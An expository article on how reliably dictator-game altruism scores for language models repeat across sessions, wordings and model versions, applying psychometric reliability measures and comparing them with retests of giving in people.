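# Test-retest reliability of language-model altruism scores across sessions and model versions

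## Altruism scores from economic games, and what it means to repeat them

The dictator game is an economic experiment in which one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and chooses how much of it to give to a second player, who has to accept that amount. Economists have run the game with people for decades. Researchers now also run it with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and use the average amount a model gives away as a measure of its altruism.

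Test-retest reliability is the degree to which repeating the same test on the same subjects gives the same scores. For example, researchers can test a person in March and again in May, then compare the scores. What counts as the same subject is less obvious with a language model, because the developer can alter the model between March and May and keep the name. It is also less obvious what counts as repeating the test.

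### One prompt and its score

In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) print the prompt they gave to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model with publicly downloadable weights. It opens with "You are a decision maker. You are paired with another player." In the next message, they tell the model to divide 100 dollars and reply with only a single integer x, the number of dollars the other player gets. The model keeps the rest.

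An answer of 50 is a giving share of 0.5 and an answer of 20 a giving share of 0.2. The altruism score is normally the mean of these shares over many runs, a run being one answer by a model to one prompt. Zhang and colleagues took a shortcut. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and with an open model a researcher can read these probabilities directly. They took the ten most likely tokens, kept those that were valid transfers, and computed the weighted mean. With pᵢ for the probability of transfer xᵢ and E for the sum to be divided:

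score = Σ pᵢxᵢ / (E · Σ pᵢ)

Suppose a hypothetical model puts probability 0.80 on 50, 0.10 on 40, 0.05 on 0 and the remaining 0.05 on tokens that are not numbers. Its score is (40 + 4 + 0) / (100 × 0.95), or about 46 percent. The real model scored 46.4 percent under the prompt above. It scored 49.1 percent when the opening line described a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 percent when it described a "selfish" one. If a provider hides the probabilities, researchers have to collect answers and average them.

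Some versions of the game offer only two options, so the result is a giving rate, the fraction of runs in which the player gives. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol, 2024) includes "extreme" dictator games, in which the dictator hands over everything or nothing. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) uses a similar donation game, in which the model either gives part of its endowment to a partner or keeps it all, usually with 24 decisions per condition. If 14 of the 24 are gifts, the giving rate is 0.58, and one more gift would raise it by about four percentage points. A giving rate is not interchangeable with the average share given, because a model that always gives half in the 100-dollar game scores 0.5 there but can't choose half in an all-or-nothing game.

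The usual human benchmark is Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator experiments, which put mean giving at about 28 percent. Capraro and colleagues found a similar mean of 30.6 percent across 94 conditions of the standard game. According to *Dictator games*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of reproduction studies, Zhang and Ortmann re-examined Engel's analysis in 2014 and found it robust with one important exception. They found that giving drops markedly when the dictator can also take money from the recipient, an effect Engel had reported as not significant.

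Human giving clusters at a few amounts, which the mean doesn't show. In the 41 studies for which Capraro and colleagues had the full distribution, 34.7 percent of people gave nothing, 25.9 percent gave half and 8.5 percent gave everything. Language models tend to cluster at the equal split. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, tested eight models and found that most centred on 50/50. This matters for reliability because a model that nearly always answers 50 will produce a steady score regardless of its other traits.

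### Why giving counts as altruism

Researchers read giving in the dictator game as altruism because the recipient can neither reward nor punish. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it, so any positive transfer needs another explanation. In the ultimatum game, the recipient may refuse the offer, which leaves both players with nothing, so an offer of 50 dollars may come from generosity or from caution. In the prisoner's dilemma, whether each player cooperates depends partly on what they expect the other to do. Capraro and colleagues preferred the dictator game because the dictator's choice depends on preferences alone.

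The Llama model that gave away 46.4 percent as dictator sent only 16.4 percent of its endowment as investor in a trust game, where the amount sent is tripled and the other player may return some of it. Pooling the two figures into one "prosociality" score would mix generosity with trust that the other player will return money. Forecasts of human giving are also distinct from a model's own choices. When Capraro and colleagues asked GPT-4 how people would play, it predicted that they would give an average of 42.4 percent.

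Altruism is not the only possible explanation for these scores. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also lists fairness norms and concern for self-image, and Einwiller and colleagues suggest that models may over-rely on the equal split as a safe answer. Models also play without real money. A score must repeat to measure a lasting trait, but even perfect repetition would not show that the trait is altruism.

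### What takes the test

A language model writes its reply by sampling, which means drawing each token at random according to its probability. The same prompt can therefore yield 50 now and 40 a minute later, even though the model has not changed. The temperature setting, T, controls how random the draw is by raising every probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results. In the invented example above, 50 is eight times as likely as 40 at a temperature of 1, 64 times as likely at 0.5, and less than three times as likely at 2. The altruism score rises from 0.46 to about 0.50 at the lower temperature and falls to 0.40 at the higher one. Two laboratories that use different temperatures could therefore report different altruism scores for the same model.

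The effect of temperature varies by model. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had open models play matching pennies, a two-action game that predictable players lose. Raising the temperature from 0.25 to the highest setting retained increased the share of replies that chose the less common action from 9.3 to 31.4 percent for Qwen3.8, but only from 1.5 to 6.9 percent for Gemma 4. Wu and Xiao tested one model at temperatures from 0 to 1 and got identical results throughout, presumably because its probabilities were too lopsided for rescaling to matter.

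The system prompt is a set of instructions that the deployer places before the user's message. In the 100-dollar prompt, it is the opening line about the decision maker. Einwiller and colleagues used "You are a helpful assistant" as their default, and several models became much more generous when they replaced it with the long system prompt from DeepSeek's chatbot. Many models also have a setting that controls whether they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned an open reasoning model on harmful advice and found that its answers shifted steadily with reasoning off but barely moved with reasoning on, except at the highest doses. If this setting isn't recorded, a retest may compare answers given with reasoning to answers given without it.

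Model names also cause trouble, because the identifier a user enters to reach a commercial model, such as "gpt-4o", may be an alias for something more specific. In *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user notes that "gpt-4o" points to "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" and asks when that began. The longer name denotes a snapshot, a dated state of the model that the provider says it keeps fixed. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows the same arrangement for a newer family, with "gpt-5.6" routing to "gpt-5.6-sol".

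A release is a new model that a developer publishes in the same family, as GPT-5.6 followed GPT-5.5. Providers also update models in place. OpenAI announced such an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in both ChatGPT and the API, on May 28, 2026. A silent change is one the provider does not announce, so outsiders can detect it only from the model's behaviour. Snapshots, which are dated versions of a model, are the obvious protection, but providers do not offer them for every model. In *Feature Request*, another post on the forum, a user asked OpenAI for a snapshot of GPT-5's fast variant so that published results would stay reproducible.

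### Four ways to repeat the test

The simplest repetition is to send the same prompt to the same snapshot with every setting unchanged. If two batches of 100 runs give nearly the same mean, sampling noise is small at that batch size. If the means differ, the cause is sampling noise rather than a change in the model's generosity, and more runs will reduce it. People remember a test they have taken, but a model that starts from an empty context has no record of earlier attempts, so a researcher can repeat the prompt a thousand times. Stable scores on one prompt are limited evidence of reliability, though, because a model that replies 50 every time to one wording may reply quite differently to another.

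Rewording the question tests whether an altruism score depends on the wording. Zhang and colleagues replaced "divide" with "allocate" in one variant and described the transfer as a payment that the other player receives in another. Einwiller and colleagues wrote ten neutral wordings and ran each ten times. A score that holds across such versions describes how the model plays the dictator game. If each wording gives repeatable scores but the scores differ between wordings, they depend on the wording as much as on the model. Changing the amount is a borderline case, because people tend to give a smaller share as the amount grows, so a model that does not give the same share of every sum is not necessarily inconsistent. *Sparks of Rationality* uses pots from 5 to 15 dollars, and Zhang and colleagues go up to 128.

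Researchers can also send the original prompt to the same model identifier days or months later. A steady score suggests that the provider changed nothing that affects this prompt. If the score moves more than it does between same-day repeats, something behind the identifier has probably changed. Wu and Xiao saw one model's giving rate rise from roughly 0.6 to 0.93 within days under an unchanged name. Such jumps are not typical. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models yield to a user's doubts, repeated its prompts after a month and detected a shift in only 2 of 41 comparisons. In one condition, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash's result moved by 29 percentage points on an identical prompt.

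The inference also requires the researcher to change nothing between tests. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), the models' ratings differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. But the order of the questions also changed daily, which may explain part of the difference.

The last repetition gives the test to the next release, which is a different model by design. An unchanged score may mean that the developer did not change how much the model gives, or that both releases default to an equal split. A changed score may reflect a different level of generosity, a different reading of the prompt or a new default setting. The other three repetitions indicate how large a gap to expect even without a new release. A fall from 0.46 to 0.38 between releases is weak evidence of a real difference if a neutral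 rewording shifts either model's score by 0.10.

### Why further rounds are not a retest

Repeated answers within one conversation depend on one another because a chat model receives the whole conversation as input each time it replies. If the question is asked ten times, the input for the tenth reply includes the nine earlier questions and answers. The model may copy its first answer, which makes the score look steadier than it is, or give less because it has already given. Ten rounds in one conversation therefore carry less information than ten separate sessions, which are conversations that each start with an empty context and share no history. Wu and Xiao accordingly use a single call in an isolated session as their unit of analysis.

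*Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) offers evidence that earlier conversation affects a model's answers. Across 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model, an appreciable share of repeated questions got different answers in different contexts. Sampling noise may account for some of this, but noise alone would not explain why the inconsistency was generally more common in conversations that stayed on one topic. *CAPE* (2025) criticises personality tests of language models for ignoring earlier conversation. That criticism is fair if the aim is to predict how a model behaves in the middle of a long chat, but a retest needs an empty context to make the two answers comparable.

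### What a comparison has to establish first

Developers revise their models often, and a user, regulator or researcher may want to know whether a revision made a model more generous or more selfish. An altruism score can show this only if it stays stable when the model has not changed. Kaplan calls the check for this a null test. The tester draws two independent samples from the same unchanged model, compares them as if they came from different models, and sees whether the difference is zero. Any difference is noise, and the effect of a real change has to exceed it.

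Anyone who plans to compare releases needs to repeat the test on the old model, across days and wordings, before it is shut down. After that, nobody outside the company that runs it can measure how much its score varied. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of models due for removal, has an entry dated May 8, 2026 for "gpt-5.2-chat-latest" and "gpt-5.3-chat-latest".

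## How psychometric reliability applies to a language model

Psychometrics, the theory of psychological measurement, starts from a simple assumption about test scores. Every observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E

The true score is the average that a subject would reach over endless repetitions of the same test. "True" refers only to this average, whatever the reason for the answers. The error is the difference between that average and a single result. Endless repetition is hypothetical for people but nearly practical for a language model. Zhang and colleagues came very close to a true score for one prompt by calculating from token probabilities, without sampling any answers.

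### Reliability as a share of variance

If errors average out to zero and have nothing to do with the true scores, the variance of the observed scores (their average squared distance from the mean) splits into two parts. Reliability is the part that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

The coefficient runs from 0, when all the differences between subjects are noise, to 1, when none of them are. Psychologists test people twice to estimate this coefficient. A person's two scores are T + E₁ and T + E₂. If the errors are independent, the scores have only T in common, so their covariance across people equals Var(T). Dividing by the total variance gives the correlation between the two scores, which equals the reliability. This argument assumes that true scores don't change between the two tests. If some people become more generous in the meantime, the correlation falls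 even though nothing is wrong with the test.

Low reliability also limits what a score can predict. Lin (2027) points out in *From Prompts to Constructs* that a score's observed correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of its reliability. At a reliability of 0.40, the correlation can be at most about 0.63. If altruism scores fail to predict how models behave in another task, noise in the scores may be the whole reason.

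The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the usual estimate of this share of variance. It has several forms, and they can give quite different numbers for the same data. Suppose three invented models give 20, 35 and 50 percent in March and 30, 45 and 60 percent in April. Their order and spacing are the same, so the ICC for consistency is 1. The ICC for absolute agreement is only 0.82, because it counts the general rise of ten points as error:

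consistency = Var(models) / (Var(models) + Var(error))

absolute agreement = Var(models) / (Var(models) + Var(occasions) + Var(error))

Ranking models requires only consistency, but reporting that a model gives 46 percent, or comparing that figure with the human average of 28 percent, requires absolute agreement.

Researchers also have to say whether the ICC describes a single score or an average. Averaging k independent scores divides the error variance by k but does not change the variance between models, so the ICC for an average is higher. Two papers using the same prompt could report very different reliabilities if one averages 100 runs per model and the other takes a single run.

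Cut-offs for acceptable reliability are set by convention and vary between fields. Lin gives 0.70 to 0.90 as common benchmarks for established human tests, and cites retest reliabilities of 0.76 to 0.84 over eight weeks for the Big Five Inventory-2, a standard personality questionnaire. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, treats an ICC below 0.60 as poor to moderate and one of 0.60 to 0.75 as moderate to good. He credits the 0.60 cut-off to a 2021 paper by Clark and colleagues on human evaluation of machine-written text. A cut-off also means little unless the form of the ICC is specified. The three invented models, for example, pass a threshold of 0.90 for consistency but fail it for absolute agreement.

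### Error in percentage points

An ICC has no unit, so it is no help in deciding whether a fall from 46 to 38 percent is large. For that, researchers use the standard error of measurement, which is the typical distance between an observed score and the true score. It is the square root of the error variance, and it has the same unit as the score:

standard error of measurement = √Var(E) = SD(X) × √(1 − reliability)

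When a researcher subtracts one score from another, both contribute error. The variance of the difference is twice Var(E), so its standard deviation is √2 times the standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 percent of the differences that arise from error alone lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero. This gives the smallest detectable change:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × standard error of measurement

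A difference below the limit may still be real, but the test cannot separate it from noise. Even when the model has not changed, its scores will differ by more than the limit in about one comparison out of twenty, so a tester who checks twenty prompts should expect about one false alarm.

With n independent give-or-keep decisions and a true giving rate p, sampling alone produces a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). With Wu and Xiao's usual 24 decisions and a rate near 0.5, the standard error is about 10 percentage points and the smallest detectable change is about 28, so sampling error could easily account for a fall from 0.60 to 0.40.

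### What takes the place of the person

All the coefficients above need variance between subjects, which psychologists get by testing many people. Researchers who test language models also need many subjects, but they have not agreed on what counts as a subject.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as one individual and gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They left out two standard statistics, Cronbach's alpha (a measure of how well the items of a test agree) and factor analysis, because both require a sample of individuals and nobody knows how to build a proper one from language models. Instead, they counted how many of a model's answers stayed the same when they reworded an item, reversed the answer options or changed the final punctuation mark. For comparison, they also gave the original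 and reworded items to 150 people in the United States.

Measuring the fraction of unchanged answers is a sensible way to study one model, but that fraction is not a share of variance. A model that answers 50 to every version of the dictator game would score 100 percent, and so would a model that carefully adjusts its answer to each situation, provided it gives the same answers each time. The fraction therefore doesn't show whether the test can distinguish between the two models.

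Another approach treats one model as a population. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes how researchers put a different persona, such as a short biography, before each question to obtain hundreds of simulated participants from a single model. They can then compute any reliability coefficient. Jung and colleagues report that Serapio-García and colleagues used this method to test a personality questionnaire on 18 models and found high reliability and validity for 8 of them. Jung and colleagues object that the results could depend on the choice of personas.

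The reliability coefficient depends on which personas a researcher picks, even when the model and its noise are the same. Suppose a model's answers to one dictator prompt vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, which is a variance of 144. One researcher picks personas that range from miserly to saintly, and their true scores have a variance of 400. The single-run reliability is 400 / (400 + 144), or 0.74. Another researcher picks personas that differ only in age and home town, and their true scores have a variance of 16. The reliability is then 16 / (16 + 144), or 0.10. Even a high coefficient here shows only that the game can distinguish the characters a model plays, not that the model's own default level of giving is stable.

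Yagubyan treated the questions as the subjects. He had two OpenAI models score pairs of answers to 29 tasks on a scale from 1 to 10, and repeated every scoring 50 times. The ICC for absolute agreement on a single score was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures describe how well each model's scores separate good answers from bad ones. An equivalent test of altruism would use dictator games with different stakes or recipients, and the ICC would show whether the model reliably gives more in some games than in others. If the model gave half in every game, there would be no variance between games, and the ICC would be zero or undefined.

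To compare the generosity of different companies' models, a study must treat each model as one subject. This makes the sample small and haphazard. There are perhaps a few dozen widely used models, many of them closely related, and a researcher who tests eight has eight subjects regardless of how many answers each one gives. Lin warns against treating 1,000 completions from one model as 1,000 participants, which will produce confidence intervals that are far too narrow.

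### A worked example with wordings and runs

When the subjects are models, the error comes from more than one source. The following numbers are invented. Giving shares are in percentage points, so their variances are in squared percentage points.

- Variance between models: 100. The models' average levels of giving differ with a standard deviation of 10 points.
- Model-by-wording variance: 64. Each model gives somewhat more or less than its own average under a particular wording, and the wordings that raise one model's score may lower another's. The standard deviation is 8 points.
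- Variance between runs: 144. Repeated answers by one model to one wording differ with a standard deviation of 12 points.

To estimate these variance components, a researcher runs every model several times under every wording. The spread of scores within each combination of model and wording gives the variance between runs. The amount by which differences between models change from one wording to the next gives the model-by-wording variance.

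If the score is an average over w wordings with r runs each, its reliability is

100 / (100 + 64/w + 144/(w × r))

| Design | Error variance | Reliability | Standard error | Smallest detectable change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, one run | 208 | 0.32 | 14.4 points | 40 points |
| One wording, 100 runs | 65.4 | 0.60 | 8.1 points | 22 points |
| Ten wordings, ten runs each | 7.8 | 0.93 | 2.8 points | 8 points |

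A hundred runs of one prompt take the same number of calls as ten runs of each of ten prompts, but the reliability differs greatly because repeating a prompt averages out only the noise between runs. A model's peculiar reaction to one wording is present in every run with that wording, so even a million runs of one prompt would not raise the reliability above 100 / 164, or 0.61.

A researcher who used only one wording could not separate the model-by-wording variance from real differences between models, and would estimate the variance between models at 164. The ICC for an average of 100 runs would then be 164 / 165.4, or 0.99. This figure is correct for that one prompt, but it is far too high as a reliability for giving in the dictator game, because the reliability across wordings is 0.60.

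The smallest detectable change also depends on the claim. The figure of 22 points applies when the model's reaction to the wording can differ between the two scores, as when two laboratories write their own prompts or a new release reacts differently to an old prompt. If a tester sends the identical prompt to an unchanged model twice, with 100 runs each time, the reaction to the wording affects both scores equally and cancels out. Only the run noise remains, with a variance of 1.44, and the smallest detectable change is about 3 points. So a drop of 6 points on an identical prompt is good evidence that something about the model has changed, but poor evidence that it has become less generous in dictator games generally, because a different wording might have shown no change or a rise.

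The example leaves out variation across days and settings. Drift between days would add error that more runs on a single day could not reduce.

### Why a precise test can have a low coefficient

Suppose now that the models are nearly alike, and the variance between them is 1 instead of 100. With ten wordings and ten runs each, the measurement is as precise as before. The error variance is still 7.84, the standard error 2.8 points and the smallest detectable change 8 points. But the reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 7.84), or 0.11, because the models differ so little.

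This case is realistic for altruism because many models' answers centre on an equal split. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* reports that alignment training, which developers use to make models helpful and safe, tends to make models express more similar values. If every model answered 50 every time, the true variance and the error variance would both be zero, and the coefficient would be undefined because it would be zero divided by zero.

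Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, drew attention to laboratory tasks that produce robust effects in groups but not reliable differences between individuals. *Reliability and statistical power* explains the paradox with the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a printed word. They are slower to name blue ink when the word is "red", and this effect is easy to show even in a small sample. But when researchers measure the same people's slowdown twice, the two measurements often correlate poorly.

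An experimenter who wants to show that an effect exists benefits when everyone shows it to about the same extent, but a researcher who wants to rank people needs them to differ. According to *Test-retest reliability for common tasks in vision science*, Hedge and colleagues proposed that the popular tasks may have become popular because people differ so little on them. The dictator game could have the same problem with language models. The finding that chat models give about half may be easy to repeat while a ranking of the models by generosity is mostly noise.

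Difference scores make matters worse. *The reliability of the serial reaction time task*, a meta-analysis, notes that researchers often blame low reliability on the habit of subtracting one condition from another, and a comparison of releases does exactly this. Subtraction removes the true variance that the two scores share but keeps the error of both. When the two scores have equal variance and equal reliability, the reliability of the difference is

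(reliability − correlation) / (1 − correlation)

where the correlation is the one between the two scores. Suppose that scores for old and new releases have a reliability of 0.93 each and correlate at 0.85 across model families. A ranking of the families by how much they changed would have a reliability of only 0.53. It is therefore much harder to say whose models changed most than to say whose models give most.

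To compare models, researchers should report an ICC for the score averaged over several wordings, and list the models in the sample. For tracking one model, the standard error and the smallest detectable change are better, because they are in points of giving and do not depend on which other models were tested. If the smallest detectable change is 8 points, a tester can be fairly confident that a fall from 50 to 38 is real, even if the ICC in that sample of models was 0.11.

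### Comparing retests of people with repeated runs of models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, concluded that the models' personality scores were much less stable than people's. They gave 60 people, aged 18 to 30, Chinese versions of two personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart. The correlations between the two sittings ranged from 0.716 to 0.931, including those for several reworded versions of the questionnaires. They also had four models (ChatGLM3-6B, a DeepSeek model, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B) complete the same questionnaires 100 times each in fresh sessions. They reported the mean and variance of each of the models' scores, with variances from 0.97 to 14.6, and treated these as the counterpart of the human correlations.

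A human retest correlation of 0.9 and a model's variance of 5 can't be compared directly because they are on different scales. The correlation compares differences between people with measurement error, while the variance over a model's runs measures only the error, in squared questionnaire points. One could calculate a retest correlation for a single model by pairing its first run with its second, its third with its fourth, and so on. The result would be close to zero for even the steadiest model, because the runs are independent draws around one mean and there are no differences between subjects to make the paired scores correlate.

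Wang and colleagues also state that each person's variance was close to zero, but their correlations cannot show this. The retest correlation for agreeableness was 0.764, so about 24 percent of the variance in people's scores was error. If the scores had a standard deviation of 8 points (an assumed figure, on a scale from 12 to 60), the error variance would be about 15, more than the highest variance they found for any model.

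A fairer comparison puts the models through the same formula as the people. The published means and variances are sufficient to estimate a single-run ICC across the four models for the original Big Five questionnaire:

| Trait | 60 people: retest correlation | Four models: single-run ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.84 | 0.96 |
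| Neuroticism | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Openness | 0.86 | 0.87 |

On this calculation the models are about as reliable as the people, and more reliable on four of the five traits. This comparison is weak evidence, however, because the models completed their runs under constant conditions, whereas the people had two weeks between tests. The sample is also tiny, with only two large models and two small ones. On agreeableness, the large models averaged about 57 and the small ones about 40, and this gap accounts for nearly all of the ICC of 0.95. With only the two large models, GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model, the ICC drops to about 0.16, although their scores were less noisy than those of the small models. Two models are too few to estimate reliability, but the drop illustrates how the ICC falls when the models in a sample score alike.

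In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a personality questionnaire to four models and two agent systems in five independent trials. They saw very little variance between the trials and concluded that the systems have a stable and reproducible native personality. Wang and colleagues had taken a similar statistic, variance over repeated runs, as a sign of instability, but neither group had a standard for how much variance is too much. That standard would be the variance between models when ranking them, and the smallest change that anyone cares about when tracking one model over time.

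### Reliability standards for models and the dispute over temperature 0

Several groups have tried to adapt psychometric standards to language models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) lists five forms of reliability: internal consistency, agreement between reworded versions, agreement between raters of open answers, robustness to the position of the answer options, and robustness to adversarial prompts. The list omits simple repetition over time. Jung and colleagues also concentrated on changes to the questions, though they ran every test with five random seeds. They found moderate reliability overall. Consistency was acceptable when they reworded the questions but much lower when they reversed the order of the options.

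Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes consistency across independent runs with the same prompt and settings, consistency across wordings with the same meaning, and stability across technical settings and model updates. Classical psychometrics has no counterpart to the stability requirement. Lin also requires evidence of measurement invariance (that a test measures the same thing in the same way in the groups compared) before interpreting a difference in average scores between people and models.

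Lin advises researchers to use the programming interface instead of the chat website, because a website may add memory or custom instructions and usually does not let them fix the model version. Lin also advises them to run each repetition in a separate session and to check that no software is returning stored replies to repeated questions, which would make the scores look perfectly reliable. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how variable the answers are, or stopping once the confidence interval for the mean is narrow enough. In the worked example, the standard deviation between runs is 12 points, so a margin of plus or minus 2 points takes about 140 runs. That margin covers only the variation between runs with the same wording. It does not include the model's reaction to the wording itself, which has a standard deviation of 8 points in the example.

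Lin lists silent model updates, random sampling and hardware rounding differences among the things that can disturb a retest. In terms of X = T + E (observed score = true score + error), sampling and rounding contribute to the error, but an update changes the true score. Researchers who retest a model after three months therefore can't separate a change in the true score from error unless they have already measured the error with same-day repeats.

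The treatment of temperature 0 is less settled. At this setting a model should always choose its most probable token, and so give the same answer to the same prompt. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin describes the result as near-perfect retest consistency, but cautions that the setting may be the least representative of the model's ordinary behavior. In his workflow paper he stresses that researchers still need to retest, because rounding differences, changes to the provider's infrastructure and silent updates can change answers even at temperature 0.

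Yagubyan's data support retesting. He repeatedly asked two models which of two answers was better, and counted the verdicts that differed from each model's own majority. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of these verdicts from 13.3 to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9 to 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, which still gave mixed verdicts on 7 of the 29 questions. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to the provider's systems, but he also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, which may explain some of it.

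Measuring altruism at temperature 0 would also be a problem even if the setting worked perfectly, because it replaces a model's average answer with its most probable one. A hypothetical model might give 50 dollars out of 100 with probability 0.51 and nothing with probability 0.49. It would give 25.5 dollars on average at temperature 1, and 50 dollars every time at temperature 0. If an update swapped the two probabilities, the average would fall by one dollar, but the score at temperature 0 would drop from 50 to 0. If an update instead lowered the probability of giving 50 dollars from 0.95 to 0.55, the average would fall by 20 dollars, but the score at temperature 0 would stay at 50.

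## How stable giving is in people tested twice

Economists have rarely checked whether the same person gives the same amount twice. *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) reviewed retests of experimental games across economics, psychology and marketing. It listed 18 papers on attitudes to risk but only three on altruism, trust and cooperation.

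### One decision, repeated

Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025), in *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures*, followed American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, from November 2015 to December 2019. In their dictator game, each participant divided 100 points in steps of ten. The rank correlation between the first and second decision, which compares people's places in the order from least to most generous, was 0.45 both after two years (397 people) and after four years (346 people). If giving followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that two people picked at random keep their order about 65 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

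Chuang and Schechter found no stability in rural Paraguay. In 2007 and 2009, villagers divided 14,000 guaraníes with another household, and the researchers doubled whatever they gave away. Among the 41 people who played the anonymous version in both years, the correlation was −0.11. Because the sample was small, the 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from about −0.40 to 0.21, but even the top of that range is well below the American figure. The researchers suspect that many villagers found the games confusing. Confusion would weaken the correlation because people who don't understand a game answer partly at random. Half of the villagers had five years of schooling or less, and in a separate question on risk, 19 percent in 2007 and 27 percent in 2009 preferred 50,000 guaraníes for certain to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000.

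A study of 40 German students falls in between. In *Selfish in the End?*, Brosig, Riechmann and Weimann (2007) had them play several modified dictator games three times in about three months. Chuang and Schechter calculated test-retest correlations of 0.09 to 0.48 from the raw data.

Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Nam (2014) sound more confident in *Social preferences are stable over long periods of time*. They compared what villagers in Vietnam contributed to common causes on four occasions between 2005 and 2011, and found a strong, statistically significant correlation. According to Chuang and Schechter, however, the coefficients for these 196 people range only from 0.12 to 0.28. Even at 0.28, one contribution accounts for just 8 percent of the variance in another. The occasions included real donations of money and labour as well as experiments, so the study was not a strict retest. Some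 correlation across such different situations over six years is evidence of a lasting disposition, but the coefficients don't measure the reliability of any one game.

Published figures may also be too high. Chuang and Schechter warn of a file-drawer effect, in which researchers who find no correlation between two rounds don't write up the result, or journals reject it.

### Several decisions instead of one

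Psychologists usually measure a trait with several questions. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, did this for giving. Social value orientation is the weight a person puts on other people's payoffs relative to their own. Their Slider Measure consists of six decisions, each a choice along a line of possible splits between oneself and a stranger. On one of the six, for example, the other person can receive anything from 50 to 100 points, and every extra point costs the decider one point. The score is an angle:

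angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept for oneself − 50))

Someone who keeps 81 points on average and gives the other person 64 scores arctan(14/31), or about 24 degrees. The measure classifies people who score from about 22 to 57 degrees as prosocial and those from about −12 to 22 degrees as individualistic. Altruists score above that range, and competitive people, who will give up points to leave the other person worse off, score below it.

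Frei and colleagues list the earlier retests of the social value orientation slider. Murphy and colleagues found a correlation of 0.915 between sessions a week apart. In the Mechanical Turk panel, the correlation after one week was 0.79. In *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, Bakker and Dijkstra (2021) retested just under 90 students after three months and found a correlation of 0.70. A Dutch study of 495 people found correlations of at least 0.66. *Examining the test-retest reliability and stability of the social value orientation slider* (de Matos Fernandes, 2023) documents the study's six identical waves, which ran between January and June 2021.

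The Mechanical Turk panel gives the best comparison with the dictator game because the same people took both tests. The figures below are from Frei and colleagues, except for the averages over single sliders, which are calculated from their six separate coefficients. They added the personality questionnaire later, so its retest intervals are 1.5 and 3.5 years.

| Measure | Answers per score | After 2 years | After 4 years |
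|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Dictator game | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Single slider, average of six | 1 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Slider Measure | 6 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Self-reported good deeds | 14 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Big Five traits, short form | 2 | 0.76 to 0.87 | 0.74 to 0.84 |

The dictator game is about as stable as a typical single slider, so the Slider Measure's advantage seems to come from asking six times rather than from asking better questions. Carelessness or a passing mood can push one decision up and another down. Averaging the six answers partly cancels these errors but preserves the person's lasting tendency, which is present in all of them.

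The gain is smaller than the previous section's theory predicts, though. If all six sliders measured the same trait with independent errors, a reliability of 0.46 for one slider would become 0.46 / (0.46 + 0.54/6), or 0.84, but the observed figure after two years is 0.64. One reason is that the sliders pose different trade-offs, so part of what is stable in a person's answers is specific to each slider. Another is that some errors affect all six answers at once, for example if the person is short of money that day. People may also have changed in two years, which averaging within a session can't correct for.

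The short personality questionnaire is the most stable measure in the table even though it uses only two items per trait, so stability doesn't depend only on the number of questions. People may describe themselves more consistently than they behave. Chuang and Schechter found a similar contrast in Paraguay, where answers to a survey question about trust in fellow villagers correlated at 0.53 between 2007 and 2009. They suggest that respondents may have a settled self-image or feel a social norm about how to answer. If so, a stable questionnaire score is not necessarily a better measure of what people do with money.

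Averaging over different games is harder to justify than averaging over similar questions. As McAuliffe et al. (2018) recount, Peysakhovich and colleagues gave people a series of cooperation games in 2014 and found that the decisions shared a common factor, separate from the willingness to punish. They called this lasting inclination to pay to benefit others the "cooperative phenotype", but cautioned that the games are not interchangeable. An average over several games may therefore measure general helpfulness well even if it is a poor measure of giving in any one game.

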